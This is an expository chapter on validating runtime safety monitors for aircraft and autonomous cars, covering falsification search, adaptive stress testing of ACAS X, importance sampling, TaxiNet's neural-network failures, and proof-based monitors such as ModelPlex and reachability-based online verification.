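A falsification tool needs a requirement that it can grade, because a plain pass or fail gives the search no direction. Suppose an aircraft must stay within 1.5 m of the runway's centreline, and *c*(*t*) is its distance from the line at time *t*. The grade of a run is its smallest margin:

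$$\rho=\min_t\,\big(1.5-|c(t)|\big)$$

A run that strays by 0.9 m has a grade of 0.6, one that strays by 1.4 m has a grade of 0.1, and one that strays by 2 m violates the requirement and has a grade of −0.5. The first two runs pass, but the grades show that the second came closer to failure, so the search should next try conditions similar to those of the second run.

To search for misses, the engineer grades the requirement "the run stays safe or the alarm comes in time". For an "or", the grade is the larger of the two parts:

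$$\rho=\max(\rho_{\text{safe}},\,\rho_{\text{alarm}})$$

Here *ρ*_alarm can be the highest anomaly score before the deadline minus the alarm threshold. The grade is negative only if the aircraft strays too far and the alarm is late or absent. If the aircraft strays by 2 m and the score reaches 12 against a threshold of 10, the grade is 2 and the monitor has raised the alarm in time. If the score reaches only 9, the grade is −0.5 and the search has found a case the monitor missed. The two parts have different units, so the engineer should first divide each by its typical size. Otherwise one part may dominate the search.

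An optimiser then searches for conditions that lower the grade. Simulated annealing changes the conditions slightly, runs the simulator again and keeps the change if the grade falls. It occasionally keeps a change that raises the grade, so that it can leave a region where every small change would. The cross-entropy method simulates a batch of cases, selects those with the lowest grades, and draws the next batch mostly from similar conditions.

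Either method produces a specific failing run that engineers can study. But the run with the lowest grade may be a bizarre case that doesn't help them improve the monitor. For example, a car in the opposite lane can always swerve at the last moment and cause a crash that no monitor could prevent.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a game in which a learning algorithm chooses the disturbances, such as the other pilots' manoeuvres. If *xₜ* is the disturbance at step *t* and *sₜ* the state of the simulation, the algorithm receives the reward

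$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

The failure bonus *R_E* is large enough to make finding a failure the priority. The miss distance *d* guides the search until it finds one. The last line penalises improbable disturbances. Because adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, the most likely failure has the highest total reward.

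Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a runtime monitor that watches nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend, typically 20 to 40 s before a potential collision. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software in compiled form, and the researchers could not inspect its internal state. They controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the algorithm could build a tree of seed sequences, return often to promising branches and occasionally try less explored ones.

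A failure meant two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a comparison with equal computing time, plain random sampling of two-aircraft encounters found no failures.

Some failures came from the pilots' reaction time, which the simulator set at five seconds for a first instruction. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. Some failures with three aircraft came from a design flaw. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs to decide which climbs and which descends, and in rare cases all three receive conflicting messages. They then all get the same instruction and gain no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it.

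The researchers also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. They ran two simulators, one for each system, from the same seeds and rewarded the search when only ACAS X failed. Starting from 2,700 encounters, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and, with the roles reversed, 39 on which only TCAS failed. Some of the ACAS X failures happened because it alerts later than TCAS, which is also how it avoids unnecessary alerts. In one large set of simulated encounters, ACAS X issued about half as many alerts as TCAS.

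"Most likely" means most likely according to the simulator's model of pilots. Some failures involved an aircraft suddenly climbing or diving towards another. Lee and colleagues consider these failures even rarer than the model predicts, because the simulator left out the earlier warning of nearby traffic that real pilots get.

The algorithm chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause failures, so the 18% figure is not a failure rate. In large simulations that did not search for failures, a later prototype failed in 0.017% of encounters in one dataset and 1.9% in another. The choice of encounters changed the estimated rate by a factor of about 100.

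### Estimating how often the monitor fails

Suppose that one trip in 100,000 contains a dangerous event that the monitor misses. With *n* randomly drawn trips and a true probability *p*, the relative error of the estimated rate is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

For a relative error of 10%, the expected number of misses, *np*, must be 100, so the engineer has to simulate 10 million trips. At 10 s of computing time per trip, that takes about three years on one processor or 28 hours on a thousand.

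Importance sampling reduces this number, as it does for rollouts during operation, by making dangerous events more frequent and weighting the results. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of trip *x* in normal traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered simulation. Each trip gets the weight

$$W(x)=\frac{P(x)}{q(x)},\qquad \hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}I_i\,W(x_i)$$

where *Iᵢ* is 1 if trip *i* contains a miss and 0 otherwise. Suppose the monitor misses a danger whenever the car ahead brakes hard, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, while low sun blinds the camera, with an independent probability of 1 in 100. The engineer makes each event happen in half the trips. A quarter of the trips then contain a miss, each with weight (0.001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.00004, and the estimate averages 0.25 × 0.00004, which is the correct 1 in 100,000. About 300 trips now give a relative error of 10%.

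The estimate is correct on average only if the altered simulation can produce every kind of failure that normal traffic can. Even then, a single test may be far off. Suppose a burst tyre causes another kind of miss, also once in 100,000 trips, and the engineer leaves its frequency unchanged. In 99.7% of tests with 300 trips, no tyre bursts, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In a few of the others, a tyre bursts in a trip with a weight of about 4, and the estimate is more than 1%, several hundred times too high. The usual error bar doesn't reveal the underestimate in the first case, because it reflects only the failures that occurred.

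The weights also affect the calculated share of dangerous events that the monitor misses. Suppose an altered simulation produces 100 dangerous events and the monitor misses five. If each miss has a weight of 0.01 and each detected event a weight of 0.001, the miss rate in normal traffic is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095) ≈ 34%, compared with 5% from the raw count.

### Accelerated driving tests

Each altered decision multiplies a trip's weight by another factor, so altering many decisions can make the weights vary enormously and the estimate useless. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues kept the number of alterations small. In their simulated traffic, almost every vehicle behaves as in recordings of real driving. A neural network sets the probability that the most critical nearby vehicle makes a dangerous move. The researchers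 trained the network only on moments when a crash was close, discarding more than 99% of the time steps.

On a two-lane highway, plain sampling would have needed 190 million drives of 400 m to estimate one driving model's crash rate to within 30%. Sampling with altered traffic needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25 km drives on three lanes, the improvement was a factor of about 940. Tests of a real car reacting to virtual traffic on two tracks reached the same precision after 156 and 117 drives. Plain sampling would have needed an estimated more than 20 million drives on each track.

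Feng and colleagues checked the method against 234 million simulated drives in normal traffic and found matching crash rates. At 1.58 crashes per 10 million drives, that benchmark contained only about 37 crashes, so its relative error was 16% and a bias of 20% could have gone unnoticed. The test also varied only the road layout and the other vehicles. It left out weather and several other conditions, which a team testing a camera-based monitor would have to add.

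The approach has since spread. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, discuss the underlying problem, which is that dangerous events are rare and the number of possible traffic situations is vast. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a driving test based on the same principle. The test mixes normal behaviour with dangerous moves and gives each some probability, in case the model that identifies the dangerous moves is wrong.

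*TeraSim* (2025) estimated a rate of 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for the planning software in Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, based on about 6,000 simulated episodes. That is roughly 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The simulator gave the planner the exact positions of all surrounding objects, so the estimate excludes crashes that start with a perception error. Testing a monitor in the same way would not show whether it can catch such errors.

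*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects 118 test cases from recordings of human drivers instead of simulated traffic. The pool contains 55,920 ordinary 15-second segments and 90 crashes. The selection has to include rare situations, and weights make the chosen cases match the distribution of the whole pool. If the 118 cases were a plain random sample, passing all of them would show only that the system fails in fewer than about 2.5% of such segments. A claim about much rarer crashes therefore depends heavily on the weights. The pool also excludes single-vehicle crashes, so a monitor has to be tested on those separately.

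### A neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates scenarios, runs them in a simulator and grades the results. Boeing initially kept the training images secret, so the testers did not know where the network might be weak.

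The researchers described the conditions in a short program. The time of day ranged from 6 am to 6 pm, with six types of cloud and varying rain. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline, up to 2,000 m along the runway and up to 30° off course. Each run in the X-Plane flight simulator lasted 30 seconds. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there.

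Random sampling was enough to find failures. In more than 4,000 randomly drawn runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55.2% of the time and left the runway in 9.1%. Plotting the grades against each condition showed that TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning and veered off the runway where a second runway crossed it and the markings disappeared.

TaxiNet also performed poorly on clear afternoons, a third weakness that was harder to explain because the images were bright and sharp. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the images at that time. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations in performance disappeared. They also repeated the failing cases but gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate. Every run succeeded, so the fault was in the network, not the controller.

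They retrained the network on new images from the same range of conditions:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New, drawn at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, spread evenly over the conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, with more from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network did better at the crossing than the other two retrained networks but worse on the rest of the runway. Adding images of a known failure can also lower a network's success rate, which fell from 82% to 73% when the researchers continued training the network from the second row with extra images of the crossing. A team that fixes a failure therefore has to repeat the whole test, including the cases that passed before. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system,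 though TaxiNet was only a prototype.

The researchers also used the cross-entropy method to locate the remaining failures of the network in the second row. After about 1,200 runs, the search was drawing 79% of its starting positions from the 200 m stretch that contains most of the crossing. It had automatically found the same region that the researchers had earlier identified from a graph.

### The monitor learned from simulated runs

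Torfah and colleagues used the same toolkit to build a monitor for TaxiNet that hands control to a safe controller when conditions are unsuitable. They ran 500 simulations and labelled each moment by whether the aircraft would soon stray too far from the centreline, now defined as more than 2.5 m. They set the lookahead to five time steps to leave time for the handover. They then trained a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no checks, to predict the label, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses.

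The first monitor used the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, which matches the shadow problem. But in many simulations, nothing stopped the aircraft from leaving the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor's inputs didn't include skid marks, so the researchers added them. The second monitor raised an alarm after ten time steps on a skid-marked stretch, and the safe controller brought the aircraft back to the centre.

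A condition that looks harmless in a few tests can still matter in a form that nobody has tried. In the 2020 study, Fremont and colleagues initially included a tyre mark among the conditions but removed it because experiments showed that its effect was negligible. That may have been true of the marks they tried, though Torfah and colleagues explain that the aircraft can recover from a small patch but not from a long one.

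Torfah and colleagues stress that a monitor may use only data that will be available and reliable in operation. A simulator can easily provide information about skid marks, but on a real runway the obvious way to detect them is with a camera, and the camera images caused the network's errors. An up-to-date map of the marks would be one alternative.

The published results show example runs but do not include a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. Moments within a run are correlated, so the 500 simulations provide about 500 independent examples. A condition that occurs in 0.1% of runs has a 61% chance of being absent from all of them, in which case the decision tree cannot learn from it. Torfah and colleagues say that monitors learned this way lack the hard guarantees that many monitors built from written requirements provide. They also recommend running falsification on the system with its monitor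 attached, which produces concrete examples of the monitor's failures.

### The gap between simulation and reality

A simulator can misrepresent how a car brakes, what a camera would record, how people behave and how often each situation occurs. For instance, X-Plane seemed to draw rain only when the rain setting was at least about 25%, so tests labeled as rain at lower settings would have shown dry weather.

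Errors in simulated human behaviour are harder to spot. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing simulations of dangerous traffic because their behaviour, motion and mix of situations are unrealistic. It uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated drivers.

Even a simulator trained on real driving can get the frequency of crashes wrong, because the recordings contain so few. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) acknowledges this and adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of error, so that the simulated crashes better match accident statistics. The adjustment assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the crashes it causes. This assumption fails when a crash requires two errors at once, such as one driver braking late while another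 looks away, because doubling the frequency of both errors quadruples the crashes. Agreement with the statistics used for the adjustment is also weak evidence that the simulator is right about anything else.

The most direct check is to repeat simulated cases on a test track. Teams may be tempted to repeat only the failures, but the cases that passed can matter more. Suppose 2% of simulated cases fail. On the track, 12 of 20 simulated failures fail again, and so does one of 20 cases that passed in simulation. The estimated real failure rate is then

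$$0.02\times\frac{12}{20}+0.98\times\frac{1}{20}\approx 6.1\%$$

This rate is three times the simulated one, mostly because of cases that had passed in simulation. It is also very uncertain, because one failure in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. A team that repeated only the cases that failed in simulation would have concluded that the simulator was too pessimistic.

Some simulators also give different results when an engineer repeats the same case. If the controller and the simulator run as separate programs, a busy computer can change which camera image the controller receives at a given moment. Torfah and colleagues mention this variation as one reason their training data contained contradictory labels. Adaptive stress testing depends on exact repetition, because the algorithm returns to an earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led to it.

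A failure can seem to disappear because results vary between runs. A case that fails in 30% of repetitions has a 70% chance of passing a single repetition, even if nobody has fixed anything. Ruling out a failure probability of 30% or more with 95% confidence takes nine passes in a row. Before starting a search, an engineer should repeat a few dozen cases several times each and measure how much the grade changes. If it varies by 0.5 m between identical runs, an optimiser guided by differences of 0.1 m is responding to noise.

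### Failures too rare to test for

By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand systems running day and night. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing therefore cannot establish rates this low.

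*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes a similar calculation for cars. Americans die in traffic at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take more than 12 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would take about 8.8 billion miles. Testing against the rate of ordinary crashes is more realistic. Feng and colleagues put the human rate at 1.9 per million miles, so about 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is no higher.

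Importance sampling can reduce the number of simulated miles, but it cannot reveal a failure that the simulator leaves out, such as the load falling off the lorry in the earlier example. Suppose an accelerated test gives a failure rate of one in a billion hours, and there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits a failure that happens once in a million hours. The expected rate is then

$$10^{-9}+0.01\times10^{-6}=1.1\times10^{-8}$$

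or 11 times the test result.

### When a search finds nothing

The search found no failure in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues point out that, in each case, either no failure was reachable from the starting point or the algorithm missed it. The same uncertainty applies to any falsification tool that finishes without finding a failure.

The 3/*n* rule does not help here, because it applies only to independent runs drawn from a fixed distribution. An optimiser chooses each run based on earlier ones and may make thousands of runs in one harmless region. Suppose a monitor fails only when each of six conditions is within a particular 5% of its range. That region makes up 0.05⁶, or about one part in 64 million, of all combinations. An optimiser will find it quickly if the grade falls steadily towards it. But if the grade is flat everywhere else, the optimiser does no better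 than random sampling, and even 10 million random runs would have only a 14% chance of finding the region.

To conclude anything from a search that finds no failures, the engineer needs an argument about the cases between the tested ones. One such argument relies on a limit to how fast the grade can change. Suppose only the time of day varies, over 12 hours, and the grade changes by at most 0.1 m per minute. If the engineer tests every ten minutes, every moment is within five minutes of a test, so its grade is within 0.5 m of a tested grade. If all 73 tests have grades above 0.5 m, no failure can occur between them.

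With six conditions and 73 values of each, the same argument requires 73⁶ runs, or about 150 billion. The limit on the rate of change is also hard to justify for a neural network. TaxiNet's performance collapsed within a short stretch of runway at the crossing and fluctuated as the shadow moved across the image. A complete grid would still cover only the conditions the engineer listed, and the list for the first TaxiNet monitor did not include skid marks.

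## Monitors derived from proofs, and what the proofs assume

The proof of a worst-case guarantee covers every case that its assumptions allow, including those that engineers never test. For some systems, an engineer can derive the alarm condition directly from the proof. The simplest example is a car that has to stop before it reaches an obstacle.

### A braking rule with a proof

Every *T* seconds, the monitor checks whether the main controller may keep control until the next check. If not, a fallback controller brakes. The engineer assumes that the obstacle is stationary, that the car accelerates at no more than *a*, and that the brakes slow it at a rate of at least *b*.

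The worst thing the main controller can do before the next check is to accelerate as hard as possible. The car then covers a distance of *vT* + *aT*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *aT*, from which it still has to stop. The free distance *d* must therefore satisfy

$$d>vT+\frac{aT^2}{2}+\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}$$

With *v* = 20 m/s, *T* = 0.1 s, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b* = 6 m/s², the right-hand side is 36.0 m. That is 2.7 m more than the stopping distance alone, to allow for the 0.1 s between checks.

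The proof shows that the car always has room to stop, meaning *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*). Suppose the car has room to stop at one check. If the monitor's condition holds, the car will still have room at the next check, whatever the main controller does. If the condition fails, the fallback brakes. During braking, the stopping distance shrinks at least as fast as the free distance, so the car still has room to stop. By induction, a car that starts with enough room never hits the obstacle.

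A property that stays true in this way is called an invariant. An alarm raised only when the invariant fails would come too late. At 20 m/s and 33.5 m from the obstacle, the car still has barely enough room to stop, but by the next check it is 2 m closer and no longer does.

Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The monitor should then require 53.0 m, but it still requires only 36.0 m. It approves the car at 40 m from the obstacle, although the car needs 50 m to stop even if it brakes at once. If the car holds its speed, the monitor triggers the brakes when the obstacle is 34 to 36 m away, and the car hits it at about 11 m/s. The proof is still correct, because it applies only when the brakes deliver the deceleration it assumes.

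The engineer could use 4 m/s² in the proof, which would make the monitor safe on both roads, but on a dry road it would brake 17 m earlier than necessary. Covering ice, with a deceleration of 1 m/s², would require 206 m of free road at all times.

### Checking that the real system fits the model

A monitor can also check whether the proof still applies. Mitsch and Platzer (2014), in *ModelPlex*, derive such checks automatically from a proof. They accept that every model deviates from the real world. The proof applies to the system only if the system fits the model.

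The method starts with a proven statement of the form

$$\varphi\rightarrow[\alpha^*]\,\psi$$

Here *α* models one control cycle, both the software and the physics, and the star means any number of repetitions. The square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies *φ*, every sequence of cycles ends in a state that satisfies the safety requirement *ψ*.

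At runtime, the monitor checks whether at least one run of the model *α* leads from one measurement, *x*, to the next, *x*⁺. Mitsch and Platzer write this as ⟨*α*⟩(*x* = *x*⁺). They give the formula to a theorem prover, which simplifies it until only arithmetic conditions on the measurements remain. The prover cannot prove the formula itself, because its truth depends on the measurements, so the remaining conditions become the monitor. If every pair of successive measurements passes, the whole run fits the model.

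This division of labour keeps the runtime work small. Evaluating an arithmetic formula for given numbers takes time proportional to its length. Proving such a formula for all numbers can take time that grows doubly exponentially, so the prover does this before deployment.

Mitsch and Platzer's running example is a water tank. Let *m* be the height of the tank, *x* the level, *ε* the longest time between checks and *f* the commanded rate of rise. Leaving aside the limits on outflow and on negative levels, the conditions are

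$$f\le\frac{m-x}{\varepsilon},\qquad x^{+}=x+f\,t,\qquad 0\le t\le\varepsilon$$

where *t* is the time since the last check. Suppose the tank is 1 m high, the level is 0.95 m and the checks are 10 s apart. The level may then rise by at most 5 mm/s. If the software commands 8 mm/s, the controller monitor rejects the command before it reaches the valve. If the software commands 4 mm/s, the level should be 0.99 m after 10 s. A reading of 0.995 m violates the second condition, so the model monitor raises an alarm. Water may be leaking in through another valve.

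A third check, the prediction monitor, allows for disturbances that have not yet happened. If the real rate can exceed the command by up to 1 mm/s, this monitor accepts commands of at most 4 mm/s. The engineer has to supply the 1 mm/s bound. Without such a bound, the monitor still detects deviations whenever it takes a measurement, but Mitsch and Platzer promise only a best effort at limiting the harm.

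The model monitor would detect the wet road, but too late. Under the model, the fallback's braking reduces the speed by at least 0.6 m/s between checks. On the wet road the speed falls by only 0.4 m/s, which the monitor detects 0.1 s after braking begins. By then the car is less than 36 m from the obstacle and needs about 50 m to stop. A model monitor can miss a false assumption until the system depends on it. In this case, earlier driving may not have exposed the problem, because gentle braking at 2 m/s² works equally well on both roads.

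Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove that a fallback can recover from a bad command by replacing it before it has any physical effect. To recover when the physics departs from the model, the fallback would have to step in as the departure begins, and the physics would have to follow the model from then on.

The 2018 paper also extends the method to inaccurate sensors and to actuators that do not exactly follow commands, for example because the wheels slip. The proof then has to hold for every true value compatible with the reading. If the car's measured distance can be wrong by 1 m and its measured speed by 0.5 m/s, the monitor has to treat the car as 1 m closer and 0.5 m/s faster than measured. This raises the required distance from 36.0 m to 38.8 m.

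These checks also miss a constant offset in the tank's level sensor, as detectors based on residuals can. The proof covers the offset only if the engineer allowed for a sensor error of that size.

### Computing every lawful future

The braking rule deals with one stationary obstacle. In traffic the obstacles move, and nobody can derive a rule in advance for every arrangement of vehicles and pedestrians. Online verification instead constructs a new proof for each situation while the car drives. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated the idea in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

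The calculation uses reachable sets. If the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s², it will be between 16 and 21.5 m further along the road after one second, and between 24 and 46 m after two. Unlike a sample of rollouts, the reachable set always includes the future in which the car ahead brakes hardest.

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff explain how a car can use these sets. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path based on what other road users will probably do. The verification software then computes every place they could legally occupy. It finds the last point on the proposed path from which the car can still escape, and plans an emergency path from there. The emergency path must avoid all of those places and end in a state that stays safe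 indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.

The car may follow the proposed path only as far as the escape point, and only if the software has found an emergency path. In the next planning cycle, the software tries to verify a new plan. If it can't, the car continues on the old plan, including the emergency path. The car therefore always has a verified way to reach safety, by the same induction as for braking.

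Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident provided that other road users obey the traffic rules. They tested the software in critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car followed only safe paths, even with a planner that ignored all other road users.

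*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports more than a hundred tests with a BMW 7-series. Moving vehicles and pedestrians in the driving experiments were simulated. By the 3/*n* rule, a hundred runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 3%. The safety claim rests on the proof, and the driving tests help check its assumptions, such as that the computer is fast enough and that the car follows the planned path.

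Legal safety does not cover a driver who runs a red light, though Pek and Althoff's prediction adjusts when an individual road user misbehaves. They see it as an advantage that, after a collision, one can show that someone else broke the rules. This helps settle liability but does not protect the passengers. Pek and Althoff also criticise the rival approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for assuming that other drivers follow common-sense rules. Their own assumption of legal behaviour is open to a similar objection, though traffic law is at least written down.

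The method places no demands on the planner, so it suits software that nobody can verify. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the driving decisions. Reachability software checks a sequence of possible actions until it finds a pair it can verify as safe, while computing emergency solutions in parallel. On a motorway, the plan can end by handing control to an adaptive cruise controller already proved correct.

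### What the worst case costs

A monitor that allows for every possible future will sometimes stop the car for nothing. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 2 m from the car's lane and could walk into it at 2 m/s, arriving in one second. At 20 m/s, the car can pass first if it is within 20 m, and it can stop if it is at least 33 m away. Between those distances it can do neither. Unless it can swerve, it has to slow down beforehand. Ignoring the car's length and any delay, it needs

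$$\frac{v^2}{2b}\le v\times 1\text{ s}$$

which gives a speed of at most 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. The car would have to slow from 72 to 43 km/h for every pedestrian at such a kerb, although very few of them step out. An engineer can avoid this by assuming that pedestrians without right of way stay on the pavement. The car then drives normally, but the proof no longer covers the ones who do step out.

Pek and Althoff acknowledge that reachable sets can grow quickly and that the software may reject many plans as potentially unsafe. Their emergency paths reduce this problem because the comfortable plan needs to be safe only up to the escape point, so the car can often keep driving while the software looks for a new plan. Both developers assess their own method favorably. Pek concludes from tests on recorded traffic that the car is not overly conservative, and Althoff told Tech Briefs that the safety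 module did not reduce driving performance in simulations based on drives through Munich.

Computing time is another limitation. Pek and Althoff consider earlier methods too slow for planners that update 20 or more times a second, which leaves at most 50 ms per plan. The workload also varies with the number of road users. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore compute a coarse result first and refine it if there is time. The coarse result is more cautious, so running out of time can cause unnecessary braking but does not make the result unsafe.

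*Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) notes that the reachability problem is undecidable for general hybrid models, which combine continuous motion with software modes. However fast the computer, no algorithm can determine for every such model whether it can reach an unsafe state. Practical tools avoid the problem by computing a larger set that contains every reachable state. If this set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe. Otherwise, the system may still be safe, but the monitor has to treat it as unsafe.

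The hardest limitation to reduce is that nobody can write down some requirements. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), a survey, stresses that formal verification depends on a precise mathematical statement of what the system should do. Zheng and colleagues cite a case in which researchers verified a neural network for emergency braking together with a model of the plant it controlled, but there is no equivalent mathematical statement of what counts as a pedestrian.

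Researchers who verify image-recognition networks often prove local robustness instead, which means that small changes to a particular image do not change the network's answer. A network can satisfy this property even if it mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, as long as it makes the same mistake on every slightly altered copy of the image. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues add in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that methods for proving local robustness work only when the network has a limited number of neurons or when only a limited number of inputs change.

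Zheng and colleagues propose that when perception software labels an object "pedestrian", it should also report its evidence, its uncertainty, where and when the label is valid, and the conditions under which the software is reliable. A monitor could then check some of the assumptions behind the planner's proof. They warn that a monitor could not check every proven property, because some depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour, and others take too long to evaluate.

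### A proof-based detector against a learned one

In *Reliable and Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Safety-Relevant Systems*, Heermann, Koch and Grimm compared a detector based on reachable sets with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around examples of normal behaviour. They tested both on a simulated analogue-to-digital converter.

Before operation, their method computes every change the model allows from one time step to the next. During operation, it flags the latest pair of measurements if no permitted combination of parameters could explain it, within a tolerance for noise. The table gives the share of pairs each detector flagged, out of 100,000 in each row.

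| Data | Reachable sets | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | 0% | 10.0% |
| Correct behaviour with added noise | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| Small parameter errors | 1.4% | 15.2% |
| Large parameter errors | 74.6% | 61.3% |

The reachability detector was also faster, taking 56 to 94 microseconds per pair instead of about 256.

The detector's perfect score on correct behaviour was expected, because Heermann and colleagues generated those data from the model it uses. A real circuit never matches its model exactly. With added noise, the detector wrongly flagged 2.4% of pairs from a healthy circuit. A larger tolerance would remove these false alarms but hide more small faults.

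The support vector machine's false-alarm rate of exactly 10% probably comes from its settings, since one parameter controls roughly how many training examples fall outside the boundary. Setting it to leave fewer examples outside would have reduced both false alarms and detections. Because the two detectors had such different false-alarm rates, the test does not show which is better at finding small errors.

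The counts also do not show how many faulty circuits the reachability detector would have found. The small errors came from 1,000 runs of 100 steps each, and the 1,448 flagged pairs could be spread over all 1,000 runs or concentrated in as few as 15.

Heermann and colleagues' detector overestimates the range of normal behaviour, so within its assumptions it raises no false alarms but can miss faults. It accepted 98.6% of the pairs from circuits with small errors. The braking monitor has the opposite guarantee because it overestimates danger. It can raise false alarms, but has no misses within its assumptions. A supplier who claims that reachability analysis makes a monitor "sound" should therefore specify whether the proof rules out misses or false alarms.

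### What published guarantees assume

Li and colleagues examined 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024 and recorded 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions. They labelled each assumption by subject, sometimes with more than one label, which gave 637 labels in total. The shares below are shares of those labels, and the examples come from the braking proof.

| Kind of assumption | Share | Example |
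|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | Simple formulas describe the car's speed and position |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The obstacle stays where it is |
| Physical | 18.7% | The brakes deliver 6 m/s², and the car starts with room to stop |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The software detects the obstacle and measures its distance correctly |

Safety was the most common guarantee, but safety guarantees came with assumptions about perception less often than guarantees of performance or feasibility did. Li and colleagues consider this a gap, because a missed obstacle can make any planner unsafe. Assumptions about neural networks were also rare. Most papers treated a network as an ordinary smooth function, and the few that stated specific assumptions usually described properties from training, such as a limit on how fast the output can change.

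Many safety guarantees also hold only from certain starting states. In the braking proof, the car has to start with enough room to stop. If a crate falls off a lorry and lands 25 m ahead, a car travelling at 20 m/s does not have that room, so the proof no longer applies.

The survey includes one example of a well-stated sensing assumption, a limit on how many measurements can go missing in any window of a given length. The engineer can use such a limit directly in the braking formula. If the car never loses two readings in a row, checks are at most 0.2 s apart, and the required distance rises from 36.0 to 38.7 m.

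Li and colleagues recommend reporting how a guarantee changes when its sensing assumptions are relaxed, and doing the same for the other assumptions is also useful. For the car, a missing reading or a modest measurement error adds less than 3 m to the required distance, while a wet road adds 17 m. If an obstacle goes undetected, the monitor has no distance to check.

Li and colleagues say that their survey probably over-represents modelling and verification, and that their broad modelling label may include some assumptions about sensing or neural networks. Papers may also omit assumptions for lack of space. The figures cover only what researchers write down, and engineers of deployed systems may document more.

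### Whether the proof is worth having

Advocates of worst-case methods value never missing a dangerous situation. Pek and Althoff argue that tests can overlook one, while online verification analyses every situation the car meets. They also expect certification to take less effort, because authorities could approve an explicit model with adjustable parameters. Althoff and Dolan had already limited their guarantee to safety "with respect to the modeled uncertainties and behaviors", and Pek and Althoff do not claim an unconditional one either.

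Critics answer that the hard part of the problem has moved into those assumptions. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that existing work cannot achieve provable guarantees for systems with learned components. They argue that neural network failures are so easy to find that a perfect network for a real application seems unlikely. They propose instead to prove statistical guarantees for the components, then work out what those guarantees imply for the whole system.

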